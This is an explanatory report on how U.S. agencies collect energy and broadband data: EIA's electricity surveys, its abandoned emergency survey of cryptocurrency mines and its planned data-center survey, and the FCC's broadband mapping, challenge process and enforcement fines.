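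The protection for collecting data is narrower because it applies only within the department. EIA still needs clearance for every survey form from the White House budget office, which is outside the department. EIA must also give other parts of the department any information it holds that they ask for. Its independence lets it choose what to study, but it needs a separate legal promise of confidentiality to keep the answers from the department's regulators.

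Section 7135 also doesn't protect the administrator's job or EIA's resources. The president appoints the administrator with the Senate's consent, and the section requires the administrator to have professional experience in managing energy information, but it sets no fixed term and doesn't limit dismissal. It doesn't guarantee EIA a budget or a minimum number of staff.

EIA can publish its forecasts without anyone's permission, but it needs enough staff to write them. This became important in 2025, when the Trump administration pushed large numbers of federal employees to resign or retire early. Press reports that spring said EIA had lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees and had dropped that year's *International Energy Outlook*, a long-range forecast of world energy use.

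The losses are harder to connect to the end of any mandatory survey. In August 2025 EIA proposed to discontinue one form, on shipments of solar modules, because it said the data were no longer worth the burden of "collecting and publishing" them. Publishing is EIA's own work, so a shortage of staff may have contributed, but the notice doesn't mention one. In the same notice, EIA proposed to continue ten electricity surveys and to send several of them to more power plants.

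Congress can also weaken a survey without abolishing it. In 1986 it required EIA to survey manufacturers' energy use at least every three years, and in 1992 it shortened the interval to two. A spending law in 1996 restored the three-year interval, and another in 2014 extended it to four. A survey that Congress has specifically ordered is safer from the White House budget office, but Congress can still make it less frequent through a spending law.

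### The electric power surveys

The ten electricity surveys show how EIA uses these powers in practice. They share one control number, so EIA renews them together.

| Form | Who files | What it covers | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-860 | Power plants of at least one megawatt, including planned ones | Generators and related equipment | Yearly |
| EIA-860M | Plants about to open or change | Updates to the same inventory | Monthly |
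| EIA-861, 861S and 861M | Utilities and other sellers of electricity | Sales and revenue | Yearly, with a monthly sample |
| EIA-923, in three versions | Power plants of at least one megawatt | Output, fuel use and fuel costs | Yearly, with a monthly sample |
| EIA-930 | The 63 balancing authorities, which match supply and demand on the grid | Hourly demand and generation | Daily |
| EIA-930A | The same 63 | A list of generators | Yearly |

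EIA estimated in its notice that the surveys would take respondents about 251,000 hours a year, at a cost of $23.9 million. That is roughly two and a half hours per response. EIA counted almost 30,000 respondents, but the number of companies must be much smaller, because a plant that files three forms counts three times.

Under EIA's current instructions, a plant must file EIA-860, the basic inventory, if it is connected to the grid and its generators total at least one megawatt. The total is based on the nameplate, the manufacturer's label that gives each generator's maximum output, so anyone can check whether a plant meets the threshold by adding up the numbers on the labels.

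A hospital that makes its own heat and power with three 400-kilowatt gas generators would have to file and list all three, because their combined capacity is 1.2 megawatts, even though none reaches a megawatt alone. If two companies own a plant jointly, only the operator reports it, which prevents double counting. A planned coal or nuclear plant must be reported once its owners expect it to open within ten years, and any other plant once they expect it to open within five.

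The hospital has from early January to the end of February to file. It reports where the plant is, what fuel it burns, and what it plans to add or retire. EIA estimates that filing takes under eight hours on average, or sixteen for plants that must also describe their boilers and pollution controls.

EIA gives each plant a permanent code that links its answers on different forms, even when its name or owner changes. Grid operators must use these codes when they list generators on EIA-930A, but the Texas operator, ERCOT, found that its own names did not always match. In September 2025, ERCOT asked plants for their EIA codes, explaining that section 772 required it to answer EIA and allowed penalties if it didn't (Herrera, 2025, *2025 EIA Data RFI*). This legal duty gave ERCOT a good reason to ask its members for information it might otherwise have had trouble getting.

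EIA-923 is more intrusive because it covers what plants buy. Larger plants that burn coal, oil or gas must name their fuel suppliers, say when their contracts expire and report what they paid, to the nearest tenth of a cent per million British thermal units. To reduce the work, EIA requires only a sample of plants to report monthly and lets the rest report once a year. It also lets small utilities use a short form of the sales survey in seven years out of eight.

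Most of the checking happens as the respondent types. If a fuel price looks wrong, the software flags it, and the respondent must correct or explain it. In its instructions, EIA asks respondents to explain the figure rather than just state that it is right. Staff read each explanation and contact the company about any that are insufficient.

Most of what a plant reports on EIA-860 is public. EIA withholds only a few items, and only to the extent that FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act allow:

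- The names and contact details of the people who filled in the form.
- Each generator's tested heat rate, which is the amount of fuel it needs to make a unit of electricity.
- What the generators cost to build.

A plant's heat rate is sensitive because a competitor that knows it and the price of fuel can estimate what the plant spends on each unit of electricity and how low it could bid. EIA publishes construction costs only as averages. It releases the rest generator by generator. EIA (2026) published the first version of the 2025 data in June 2026, just over three months after the filing deadline.

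With the exception of construction costs, EIA doesn't disguise its published totals either, even where one company could work out another's figure by subtraction.

EIA warns respondents that other federal agencies may obtain their answers for regulation or law enforcement, not only for statistics. Some of EIA's other surveys promise that answers will be used only for statistics, a promise the Justice Department once challenged. Power companies may tolerate the weaker protection because power plants are hard to hide and state regulators and grid operators already know a good deal about them.

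The inventory still has gaps. Backup generators should be reported on Form EIA-860 if they meet the one-megawatt threshold, but EIA conceded in a request for emergency clearance that many were "often excluded or inconsistently captured." The Maine Attorney General (2026) quoted this admission in comments to EIA that May. Data centers are among the largest owners of such generators.

The budget office has renewed its approval of the form about every three years. The two previous versions carried expiration dates of May 2023 and July 2026, and the current one expires on July 31, 2029. EIA published its first notice for the latest renewal eleven months before the old approval expired. The next renewal is due six months into a new presidential term.

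## What happened when the Energy Information Administration turned to cryptocurrency mines and data centers?

EIA had surveyed power plants for decades before it tried to compel answers from operators of large computing facilities. It began in 2024 with cryptocurrency mines, warehouses of specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for payment in bitcoin. Electricity is usually a mine's largest operating cost.

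At the time, EIA could only estimate that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. It took a Cambridge University estimate that mines worldwide used 67 to 240 terawatt-hours a year and assumed that about 38 percent of the activity was in the United States, which gave 25 to 91 terawatt-hours. Meter readings from mine owners could have narrowed this range considerably.

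### The emergency request

EIA didn't want to wait for the ordinary Paperwork Reduction Act procedure, so it used the emergency route in 44 U.S.C. § 3507(j). The head of an agency that takes this route must determine that the agency needs the information before the ordinary procedure could finish, and that the information is essential to its mission. The agency must also be unable to reasonably follow the ordinary procedure for one of these reasons:

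- Following it is reasonably likely to result in public harm.
- An unanticipated event has occurred.
- Following it is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the collection, or to make the agency miss a deadline set by a statute or a court.

If the White House budget office agrees, the agency can skip both rounds of public comment, but the approval lasts at most 180 days.

EIA's administrator at the time, Joseph DeCarolis, argued that delay would likely cause public harm. The price of bitcoin had risen about 50 percent in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap was straining the power grid in much of the country. The budget office approved the request on January 26, 2024, within days of receiving it. On January 31, EIA announced that it would require 82 mining companies to answer.

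The cold snap was a weak reason for an emergency survey because it would end before the first answers arrived, and a monthly total can't help a grid operator on a freezing night. The rise in bitcoin's price was a better reason to want the data, but the underlying concern was not new. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), five senators and three representatives had urged the Environmental Protection Agency in 2023 to create a "mandatory disclosure regime" for cryptocurrency mines. If EIA had begun the ordinary procedure then, it might have had an approved form by the winter of 2024.

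The survey, Form EIA-862, was to run monthly from February to July. EIA asked companies where their mines were, who supplied their electricity and how much they used. It also asked about the mining machines, including their hash rate, the number of guesses they make each second.

EIA could use the answers about machines to check the electricity figures. If a company reported 10,000 machines that each draw 3.3 kilowatts, the mine should use about 33 megawatts when all of them are running. A reported average of 5 megawatts would need an explanation. But a competitor could use the same figures to work out how efficient a mine was and roughly how far the price of bitcoin would have to fall before the mine lost money.

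EIA also began the ordinary procedure for a longer-lasting version of the survey. It published the first notice on February 9 and allowed 60 days for comments, so companies could comment on that version while filling in the emergency one.

### Eight days in court

The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company with a very large site in Texas, sued in federal court in Waco on February 22 (*Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*, 2024).

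The companies couldn't safely ignore the form and wait for EIA to penalize them, because the budget office had given the form a control number. The plaintiffs therefore had to challenge the approval itself. They argued that there was no emergency and that EIA had unlawfully skipped the comment period.

They also disputed EIA's estimate that the form would take about half an hour. Riot told the court it had already spent more than 40 hours on the form. If EIA had asked for comments on a draft before sending out the form, companies could have raised this then.

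Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day. A court can grant such an order within hours to prevent harm until it can hear the dispute fully. The plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and that, without the order, they would suffer harm the court couldn't repair later.

Albright found that the plaintiffs were likely to win because the facts EIA cited fell far short of an emergency. He also accepted that they faced irreparable harm, because they couldn't recover compliance costs from the government, risked prosecution if they refused to respond, and would have to reveal proprietary information if they answered. The order stopped EIA from requiring the plaintiffs and the council's members to respond, and from sharing the information they had already submitted.

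The parties settled on March 1, before the judge had ruled on anything further. EIA agreed to do the following:

- End the emergency survey.
- Destroy the answers it had already received, and keep them confidential until then.
- Replace its February 9 notice with a new one and give the public a fresh 60 days to comment.
- Pay about $2,200 toward the plaintiffs' litigation costs.

The plaintiffs dropped the case in return. EIA lost the data from companies that had answered promptly, including any that had no objection to the survey.

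### What the court left undecided

After one day with the case, Albright decided only that the plaintiffs would probably win their challenge to the emergency clearance. Other judges don't have to follow his order, but a lawyer could cite it to warn an agency whose only evidence of an emergency is prices and the weather.

The court did not rule on whether cryptocurrency mining counts as "major energy consumption" under the 1974 act. EIA probably had the better argument about the biggest mines, some of which can draw hundreds of megawatts.

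It's also unclear when a company can sue over a clearance. The Paperwork Reduction Act bars courts from reviewing the budget office's approval of a collection contained in an agency rule. EIA's survey wasn't in a rule, so the bar didn't obviously apply. But the act's main protection for companies is a defense against penalties, and the government might have argued that it didn't entitle them to sue before facing any. The settlement left that argument untested.

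Congress could remove some of the uncertainty by naming the industry in a statute. The Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would have given EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency explicit authority to collect electricity data from cryptocurrency mines and data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill went to a committee, and EIA proceeded under its existing authority.

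### Volunteers first

Data centers posed the same problem on a larger scale. They used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. That figure excludes cryptocurrency mining. Some projections had the total doubling or tripling by 2028, but the government had no national survey to check them against.

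EIA had tried a small voluntary study of data centers some years earlier. It reported in 2021 that it had approached 50 and received nine responses. Nine data centers can't represent a national industry, particularly if the other 41 include the largest ones.

In March 2026, EIA again sought voluntary responses, this time through larger pilots for 196 companies. It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews around Washington, DC. Interviews can be useful even if a company never provides a number, because the interviewer may learn that the company doesn't understand a question or keeps the answer in another department's records.

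The administrator, Tristan Abbey, explained in an April 9 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, released by her office, that EIA was running the pilots under an existing generic clearance whose terms required responses to be voluntary (EIA 2026). Not every generic clearance has this restriction, since the Commerce Department uses one for its mandatory industrial base surveys. EIA could start quickly because it already had a clearance for testing questions, but it couldn't require anyone to answer them.

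Besides electricity use, EIA asked in the pilots about power generated on site, cooling systems, floor space, servers and the year of construction. It also asked for power usage effectiveness, the total power a data center uses divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A site that draws 15 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of computers has a ratio of 1.5. To limit the work, EIA asked each site only some of the questions, depending on its location.

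A company had to report on only one site to take part. If it could choose which one, it might well choose its newest and most efficient data center, or the one with the best records. EIA could still learn from that site whether its questions made sense, but using the answers to estimate the region's electricity use would be risky. In the letter, EIA acknowledged that the results would not be official government statistics, although it could publish research based on them.

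EIA planned a second group of pilots in at least three more states, with a revised questionnaire, and expected to finish both groups by September 30. Abbey wrote that "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)" after evaluating the results, using the ordinary notice and comment procedure.

The senators presented this as a firmer commitment than it was. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) announced success in its title, but EIA had given them only a plan. The September date was a deadline for the pilots, not for the mandatory survey. The senators did have a good argument for compulsion. They noted that data centers' contracts with utilities are often confidential and that local officials regularly have to sign nondisclosure agreements, which may prevent them from telling residents how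 much power a new data center will use.

Voltgrid News had found no published results from the pilots as of late November. The response rate alone would show whether companies had become more willing to answer since the earlier study. If the results stay unpublished, companies may have to comment on the national survey without knowing which questions EIA's volunteers found difficult.

### Form EIA-872

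EIA published its proposal for a national survey on November 27, 2026. The Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, would cover every American data center with an IT design capacity of at least one megawatt. IT design capacity is the power a site's computing equipment is designed to draw, so it excludes cooling and lighting.

EIA estimates that 1,400 respondents would each file once a year and spend 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. At EIA's rate of $94.94 an hour, that would cost each respondent roughly $830. Companies may dispute the estimate, as Riot disputed the one for mining, but this time they can do so before the form exists.

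EIA's definition of a data center can include part of a larger building. It also includes a campus of several buildings that share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an article at the legal publisher JD Supra. Including campuses should make it harder to avoid reporting by dividing a large site into small buildings. It is less clear whether a cryptocurrency mine would have to file, because its owner might argue that computers built only to guess numbers are not servers.

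Shared data centers could be harder to survey than those with one owner. In a colocation center, a landlord rents space and power to companies that bring their own equipment. The landlord knows how much electricity the building uses, but may know little about the servers inside. If EIA keeps the pilots' questions about servers, it will have to decide whether the landlord must ask its tenants or may leave the answers blank.

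Voltgrid News reports that EIA's notice neither specifies whether answers would be mandatory nor lists the questions. Abbey's letter strongly suggests that EIA intends to require answers, and the 1974 act gives it the power to do so, at least for large sites. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to tell respondents whether a collection is voluntary or mandatory, so EIA can't leave the matter open for long, and companies commenting now have good reason to ask about it.

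EIA proposes to collect the data under CIPSEA, a law that restricts survey answers to statistical use, and to publish only aggregate figures. By contrast, anyone can download most of its power plant inventory. These limits should make companies less worried about revealing proprietary information, one of the harms Albright accepted in the mining case. They would also prevent Warren from using the survey to check whether a particular company had kept its promise to pay its share of utility costs, which her office gave as a reason for wanting a survey.

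EIA plans to run the data center survey in 2027, and the schedule of its new factory survey gives some idea of whether that is realistic. EIA invited comments on the factory survey in February 2026, in *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, and published a second notice about three months later, on May 5. If the data center survey moves at the same pace, its second notice would appear in late February 2027. The budget office would then have 60 days to review it, so EIA could have an approved form by about the end of April if nobody asks for major changes.

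### Asking the utilities instead

EIA could also get some of the data from the companies that sell electricity to data centers. Congress has now ordered it to do so, 商傳媒 reports. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mainly about speeding up federal permits, requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861, the sales form for utilities, to include computing sites.

The House sent the bill to the president on December 1, as House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) announced. The president signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The instruction to EIA is now law, but utilities don't have to report anything new until EIA changes the form and the budget office approves it.

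Utilities are convenient respondents because they file every year, measure their sales precisely and have no particular reason to understate a data center's consumption. But a utility's meter can't show how much of the power went to cooling, and it misses electricity that the site generates for itself. A utility also may not know what a customer uses the power for. The revised form could therefore help check EIA-872 responses, but not replace them.

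Some utilities will also have to report large customers to a registry belonging to PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the power grid across 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The registry is not a federal database, though news reports can make it sound like one. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported in July that PJM wanted to record the location and service area of new customers with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, and whether they had their own power supply. PJM's members had preferred a voluntary registry that could match large customers with new power plants. PJM's board rejected that version because it "would not provide sufficient assurance" of enough power.

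PJM planned to use the registry to decide whose power to cut first. From June 2027, large customers without their own generation could have lost power during a shortage before PJM turned to its emergency measures, but PJM would have paid them. In October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of this plan. It found that the power cuts intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

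*Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reports that the new way of tracking large customers is going ahead. 商傳媒 likewise says the commission approved a requirement for utilities to report these customers. PJM's registry therefore has federal approval, though without the power cuts that made the plan so contentious. It covers only PJM's region, and the data go to a grid operator instead of a federal statistical agency.

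A separate proposal would apply more widely. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical rules for the grid, has asked the commission to approve reliability standards for computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and take power at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards would govern how sites affect the grid rather than create another survey.

PJM's 50-megawatt threshold applies to a customer's total peak demand, while EIA's one-megawatt threshold would apply only to the power that the computers are designed to draw. A site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 would therefore reach PJM's threshold with 40 megawatts of computing equipment. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 estimate that training one large AI model took about 25.3 megawatts in total. A site built only for that job would have to file EIA-872 but would not appear in PJM's registry.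 Many newer clusters are large enough to be covered by both.

### What EIA gained by slowing down

The table compares EIA's two attempts to survey computing sites directly.

| Step | Cryptocurrency mines | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | Mandatory, for 82 companies | Voluntary, for 196 companies |
| Public comment before the national form goes out | None | 60 days, then another 30 |
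| Budget office review | A few days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible approval | 180 days | Three years |
| How often companies report | Monthly | Yearly |
| Position as of December 5, 2026 | Ended by settlement, answers destroyed | First comment period open until January 26, 2027 |

If EIA takes the slower route of inviting comments, answering them and getting ordinary approval, a data-center company can't use the argument that won in Waco, that the agency skipped those steps. The company could still dispute EIA's authority to survey small sites or ask particular questions. But EIA's position on its statute and its questions is fairly strong, and it would have a record of companies' objections and its replies. A court would also have less sympathy for a company that had never mentioned its burden in the comments.

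Volunteers also help EIA improve the form, because they can reveal that a question is ambiguous before 1,400 respondents interpret it in different ways. If the survey works, EIA can keep running it every year, whereas the emergency mining survey would have ended in the summer of 2024 even if nobody had sued.

The main drawback is delay. EIA will have spent at least a year between announcing the pilots and sending out the national form, and the first responses will cover 2026. A data center that opens in January 2027 won't appear until companies report that year's figures in 2028. This may be tolerable for national statistics, but a utility deciding whether to build a power plant would want the data sooner. A longer process also gives opponents more time to persuade the budget office to narrow the form, or EIA to drop it.

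Even so, the emergency route would have saved EIA less time than it might seem. The ordinary procedure usually takes six to nine months. EIA could have had an approved mining survey by autumn 2024 if it had relied only on its February 2024 notice. Instead, the settlement required it to withdraw the notice and restart the comment period.

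## How does the Federal Communications Commission collect broadband data and check it?

From 2013, the FCC required internet providers to report where they offered broadband, but the form was too coarse to show which homes could get it, and the FCC didn't have a replacement running until 2022. This history suggests that EIA's testing of its data-center questions on volunteers before requiring answers may be worth the delay.

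### What Form 477 missed

The older form, Form 477, dates from 2000. At first the FCC asked internet providers only about their subscribers. According to the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2021), in 2013 it also began requiring providers to list the census blocks where they offered service, with the maximum speed in each. A census block is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes population counts. In a city it is often a city block, but in the countryside it can cover many square miles.

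A provider could list a block if it could serve just one location there. Suppose a block has 40 houses along a country road, and the cable line ends at the first. The cable company could truthfully report the block, and the FCC would count all 40 houses as served. An audit couldn't have fixed this, because the company had reported correctly. The FCC also used the data to decide which areas needed subsidies, so the other 39 households could lose their chance of a subsidized line because the first house could get cable.

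Some providers' reports were false, and the FCC did little to catch them. BarrierFree, a small provider in New York, reported that at the end of 2017 it offered service at close to a gigabit per second in census blocks containing about 62 million people across eight states. Six months earlier it had reported no coverage. The FCC announced national figures that included this claim. Free Press, an advocacy group, spotted the error in March 2019, and the FCC raised its count of Americans without broadband from 19.4 million to 21.3 million.

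In September 2020 the FCC proposed to fine BarrierFree $163,912. Comparing the company's filing with its previous one would have been enough to raise doubts, because the two implied that it had built a network for almost a fifth of the country in six months, which few companies can do.

### The Broadband DATA Act

The FCC adopted a plan in August 2019 to collect more detailed broadband data, and Congress wrote most of it into law in March 2020 as the Broadband DATA Act (47 U.S.C. 641 to 646). The act departed from the plan by barring the FCC from paying for the work out of the Universal Service Fund, which collects charges from telecommunications companies to subsidize service. As a result, the FCC couldn't build the filing system until Congress appropriated money in December 2020. Providers began filing on June 30, 2022, more than two years after the act passed.

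Congress had ordered the FCC to make these rules but exempted them from the Paperwork Reduction Act. This saved the FCC some time because it didn't have to submit them to the White House budget office.

Providers now file twice a year in the Broadband Data Collection. They report their coverage as of June 30 by September 1, and as of December 31 by March 1. Companies must file if they own or lease the facilities that reach the customer. Companies that only resell another provider's service don't file, because the FCC expected their coverage to overlap entirely with that provider's.

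INCOMPAS, a trade association, wanted the FCC to exempt companies that lease lines from other carriers from the data collection. It argued that these companies must ask the owner whether a line is available, so they can report reliably only on their existing customers, and that doing so would expose their customer lists. The FCC disagreed and did not exempt them.

*Title 47* of the U.S. Code requires everyone reporting fixed service, meaning service to a building, to use the same list of locations, which the FCC calls the Fabric. The list covers every place in the country where a company could install fixed broadband, about 116 million locations, and the FCC must update it at least every six months. With a shared list, a provider, a homeowner and a state official who disagree about service to a house can be sure they mean the same house. EIA's permanent plant codes serve a similar purpose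 for power stations.

The statute also defines what counts as available service. A provider can report a location if it already has the network in place to serve it, or if it could connect it through a standard installation. A standard installation must be completed within ten business days of a request, with no charge or delay for extending the network. The cable company on the country road could report the first house, but it could report the other 39 only if it could connect them on those terms.

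Companies must draw their service areas by methods that Congress prescribed:

| Type of service | How the provider reports its coverage |
|---|---|
| Cable, fiber and other wired service, and satellite | A digital outline of the service area, or a list of addresses or locations |
| Fixed wireless, which reaches an antenna on a building | A map of how far the signal travels, with details of the model behind it, or a list of addresses or locations |
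| Mobile | A map of 4G coverage, with details of the model behind it |

The FCC may let providers submit address lists, but it can't require them. Mobile maps must show where a phone can download at 5 megabits per second and upload at 1. At the edge of the claimed area, the chance of reaching those speeds must be at least 90 percent, with at least half the tower's capacity in use. The carrier's coverage model must also account for obstacles such as trees and buildings. Without these requirements, a carrier could claim more territory from the same towers by assuming flat ground and an almost empty network.

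At least one of the technical rules the FCC added on its own worked badly. It limited how far from certain network equipment a wired provider could claim coverage and required each provider to disclose the distance it used. After eight rounds of filings, the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) conceded that the rule had caused "substantial confusion." Staff couldn't tell whether a provider had followed the rule without data on the underlying network, which providers didn't have to include in their filings.

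Congress gave the FCC a more flexible power in the 2021 infrastructure law. Section 1703 of title 47 of the U.S. Code requires a broadband provider to give the FCC any information it requests for the maps, in the format it specifies. So the FCC can ask for network records when an ordinary filing isn't enough.

### How the FCC checks a filing

A corporate officer must examine each filing and certify that it is true to the best of the officer's "actual knowledge, information, and belief." This wording protects an officer who makes an honest mistake, but it also makes the certification a weak check if the officer doesn't understand radio models. The FCC therefore requires an engineer to certify the filing too. It originally required a licensed professional engineer, but in June 2025, after complaints about cost and a shortage of such engineers, it began accepting other qualified engineers.

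The act makes it unlawful to "willfully and knowingly, or recklessly" submit materially inaccurate or incomplete data (section 643 of the U.S. Code). The FCC treats an error as material if it substantially affects how the agency collects and uses the data. Because recklessness is enough, the FCC doesn't have to prove that a company lied. For example, a company can break the law by filing without bothering to learn the rules.

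The filing software catches some errors before a company can submit. For instance, it rejects a filing that shows subscribers in an area where the company reports no service, according to the FCC's 2022 advisory to providers, *All Facilities-Based Broadband Internet Access Service Providers Must Timely File Complete*. A company that later finds a significant mistake has 30 days to correct it. Providers with fewer than 100,000 connections can ask the FCC for help with the mapping.

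After a provider files its data, the FCC must verify the data and audit it regularly. For mobile coverage, the FCC may use speed tests along roads or records of the provider's towers. With tower records, FCC engineers model how far the signals should reach and compare the result with the provider's map. The FCC often has questions about the records, and discussing them with the provider can take weeks. Speed test data usually has fewer problems, although testers sometimes can't reach the roads in the sample.

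Congress also told the FCC to accept crowdsourced evidence, mostly speed tests that people run on their phones. The FCC uses it to supplement what companies report. A tester must give a name and contact details, certify the results and run the test outdoors between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The FCC's own app also offers a quick test that doesn't require contact details. As of May 2026, the agency did not use the quick test results in its analysis but was considering whether to start.

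A formal challenge puts more pressure on a provider because it requires a response. For fixed service, the provider has 60 days to concede or dispute the challenge. If it disputes the challenge, it has another 60 days to try to settle the matter with the challenger and send a final response. The FCC then has 90 days to decide. A provider that misses either response deadline loses automatically, and some have lost because they didn't realize they had to respond a second time.

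The whole process can take 210 days, or about seven months, while providers file new data every six months. A state that relies on the map to award grants may therefore not learn whether a disputed location has service until after the next filing.

### A disputed house in Bergholz, Ohio

In August 2022, Jefferson County Cable, a small Ohio company, reported 8,178 addresses in its first filing, including a home in the village of Bergholz. On November 30, an individual challenged the company's claim that it could provide service there (FCC, *In the Matter of Jefferson County Cable TV Inc*, 2024).

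In an email reply on January 9, the company admitted that it didn't serve the home and said it had reported service so that the government "would not allocate" more broadband money in an area where it was investing, according to TechSpot's *Ohio ISP admits lying to FCC about its fiber service area*. If the FCC's map showed the area as served, a competitor would find it harder to get a grant to build there.

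The company reported the same location again in its next filing, in March 2023. The house was one of nearly 1,500 locations in each filing that the company couldn't connect within ten business days. Those locations made up more than a fifth of the 6,605 addresses in the March filing. By then the FCC's Enforcement Bureau had begun an investigation and sent the company a letter of inquiry dated March 1. On May 19 the company removed the locations from both filings, nearly nine months after it first claimed to serve the house and 170 days after the challenge.

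A successful challenge corrects only the locations the challenger names. The other false claims came off the map because the bureau investigated the whole filing.

The bureau settled the case in March 2024 for $10,000 and two years of compliance reports. The company told the bureau that it hadn't taken the time to understand the filing instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the email, which describes a deliberate choice. But the company admitted breaking the rules, so the bureau didn't need to prove a motive.

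### Why outsiders check the map

Congress requires the FCC to use the map when it awards new broadband subsidies. The 2021 infrastructure law created a $42.45 billion state grant program and, in section 1702 of the U.S. Code, defines broadband maps by reference to the FCC's maps. The Commerce Department divided most of the money among states according to how many unserved locations the map showed in each.

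A state that found false claims of coverage could therefore get more money, and a company that wanted a grant had reason to look for a rival's exaggerations. Residents could check the claims about their own homes. But the grants also gave incumbents like Jefferson County Cable a stronger reason to exaggerate. The FCC benefited because people on both sides cared whether the claims were true, and many of them could test the claims by ordering service.

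These incentives probably work better in some places than others. A state gains little by disputing one company's coverage in a city where three others offer fast service, so that company's exaggeration may go unnoticed.

In May 2023 Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, said the agency had processed challenges to coverage data for more than four million locations. Over three-quarters of the challenges had been resolved, and most of those had changed the map. This suggests many of the first filings were wrong, at least for the locations people disputed.

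People can also challenge the Fabric, for example if it omits a new house. By May 2026 the FCC had added 644,558 locations after such challenges. Other challengers later disputed 6,402 of these, or about 1 percent, and about 0.4 percent of the 2.7 million existing locations that someone had already challenged. The FCC treated these low rates as evidence that the process was working. However, few people may have noticed the changes, because the FCC published them in monthly data files and didn't alert individual providers.

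### What the public can see

Outsiders can check coverage only because the FCC publishes it by company and location. Anyone can look up a house on the National Broadband Map, see which companies claim to serve it and at what speeds, and download the data. Under the FCC's rules, a provider can't keep its coverage confidential. Publication does most companies little harm, since they advertise their service anyway.

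The FCC is more protective of information that would help a competitor or a saboteur. It treats these as presumptively confidential:

- Each company's subscription data.
- The coordinates of fixed wireless base stations.
- The reasoning behind the technical assumptions in a wireless coverage model.
- Network records that a company submits for a verification, including the locations of cell sites.

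The FCC also withholds personal information, such as a challenger's phone number. It keeps Form 477 to collect subscriber counts, and has had to defend withholding Form 477 data in court. Companies still request confidentiality for the protected data in every round, although the FCC already presumes those data are confidential. In May 2026 the FCC proposed making the protection automatic, which would reduce paperwork for the companies and the agency.

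### Fines and warnings

The FCC's civil fines, called forfeitures, start at a base amount of $15,000 per violation. In the 2022 advisory, the FCC applied this amount to materially inaccurate or incomplete filings, and in 2024 the Enforcement Bureau also applied it to missed filings.

That September the bureau proposed fines for nine providers, apparently the first for not filing in the new collection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cracks Down on ISPs For Not Filing Broadband Data* (2024). One of them, National Telecom in Michigan, had missed three filings in two years despite several notices. The bureau proposed fining it $30,000, counting only the two filings missed in the previous 12 months. Seven others faced similar amounts, and Mobile Communications faced $15,000, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC to ISPs*. The nine fines would total about $255,000.

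Filings are due twice a year, so a company that never files would owe only $30,000 a year at the base rate. It might lose more by becoming ineligible for a grant, but that won't persuade a company that has no interest in grants. Providers must certify that they have filed on time to get money from the 2021 program.

Stimson reports in *FCC Cites 11 Firms for Not Filing Broadband Data on Time* that the bureau also issued formal warnings, called citations, to 11 companies, giving them 30 days to file or face possible fines. The Communications Act generally requires the FCC to warn a company that holds no FCC license before fining it, which may explain why the bureau issued warnings first. National Telecom, by contrast, held 40 licenses.

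Frontier, a large telephone and internet company, agreed to a larger penalty for answering a challenge falsely. Wisconsin's utility regulator had challenged 1,141 locations that Frontier claimed to serve in early 2023. Frontier conceded 72 and contested the challenges to 1,066. In May 2023, near the end of the second 60-day period, it told the FCC that Wisconsin now agreed with it about all 1,066. Wisconsin hadn't agreed, and the FCC wouldn't have reviewed the claims if the regulator hadn't objected. In December 2024 Frontier admitted that its statement was false and agreed to pay nearly $288,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Frontier Agrees to Pay $288,000 Over Broadband Data Violations* (2024).

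Frontier's penalty was almost 29 times Jefferson County Cable's, although it concerned fewer locations. Frontier is a much bigger company and had also interfered with the process meant to catch false claims. The FCC may now have less leverage in such settlements, because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that a forfeiture order doesn't finally decide whether a company has to pay, as HWG LLP's *Client Alert Update* (2026) explains.

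The FCC can also remove a company's coverage from the map without having to collect any money. In rules summarized in the Federal Register (2024), it clarified that a provider must submit detailed data to have the coverage restored. Without this requirement, a company could lose a challenge in one round and repeat its claim in the next, as Jefferson County Cable did.

### What the 2026 order changes

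The FCC adopted its latest order, numbered FCC 26-33, on May 20, 2026. It was partly a product of a deregulation campaign that the agency had named "Delete, Delete, Delete," but most of the system remains in place. These are the main changes:

- **Failed audits and verifications.** FCC staff will now correct the map themselves. Previously the company had 30 days to file a correction.
- **Challenges to the Fabric.** The FCC no longer has to notify providers of a challenge or let them respond before it updates the list. They can still dispute the result afterward.
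- **Form 477.** The form now uses the same definition of broadband as the newer collection, which removes customized business connections from its subscriber counts.

Having staff correct the map should remove false claims faster. NTCA, a trade association of rural providers, had warned that companies would have less reason to report accurately if removal were the only consequence. The FCC replied that it could still impose penalties.

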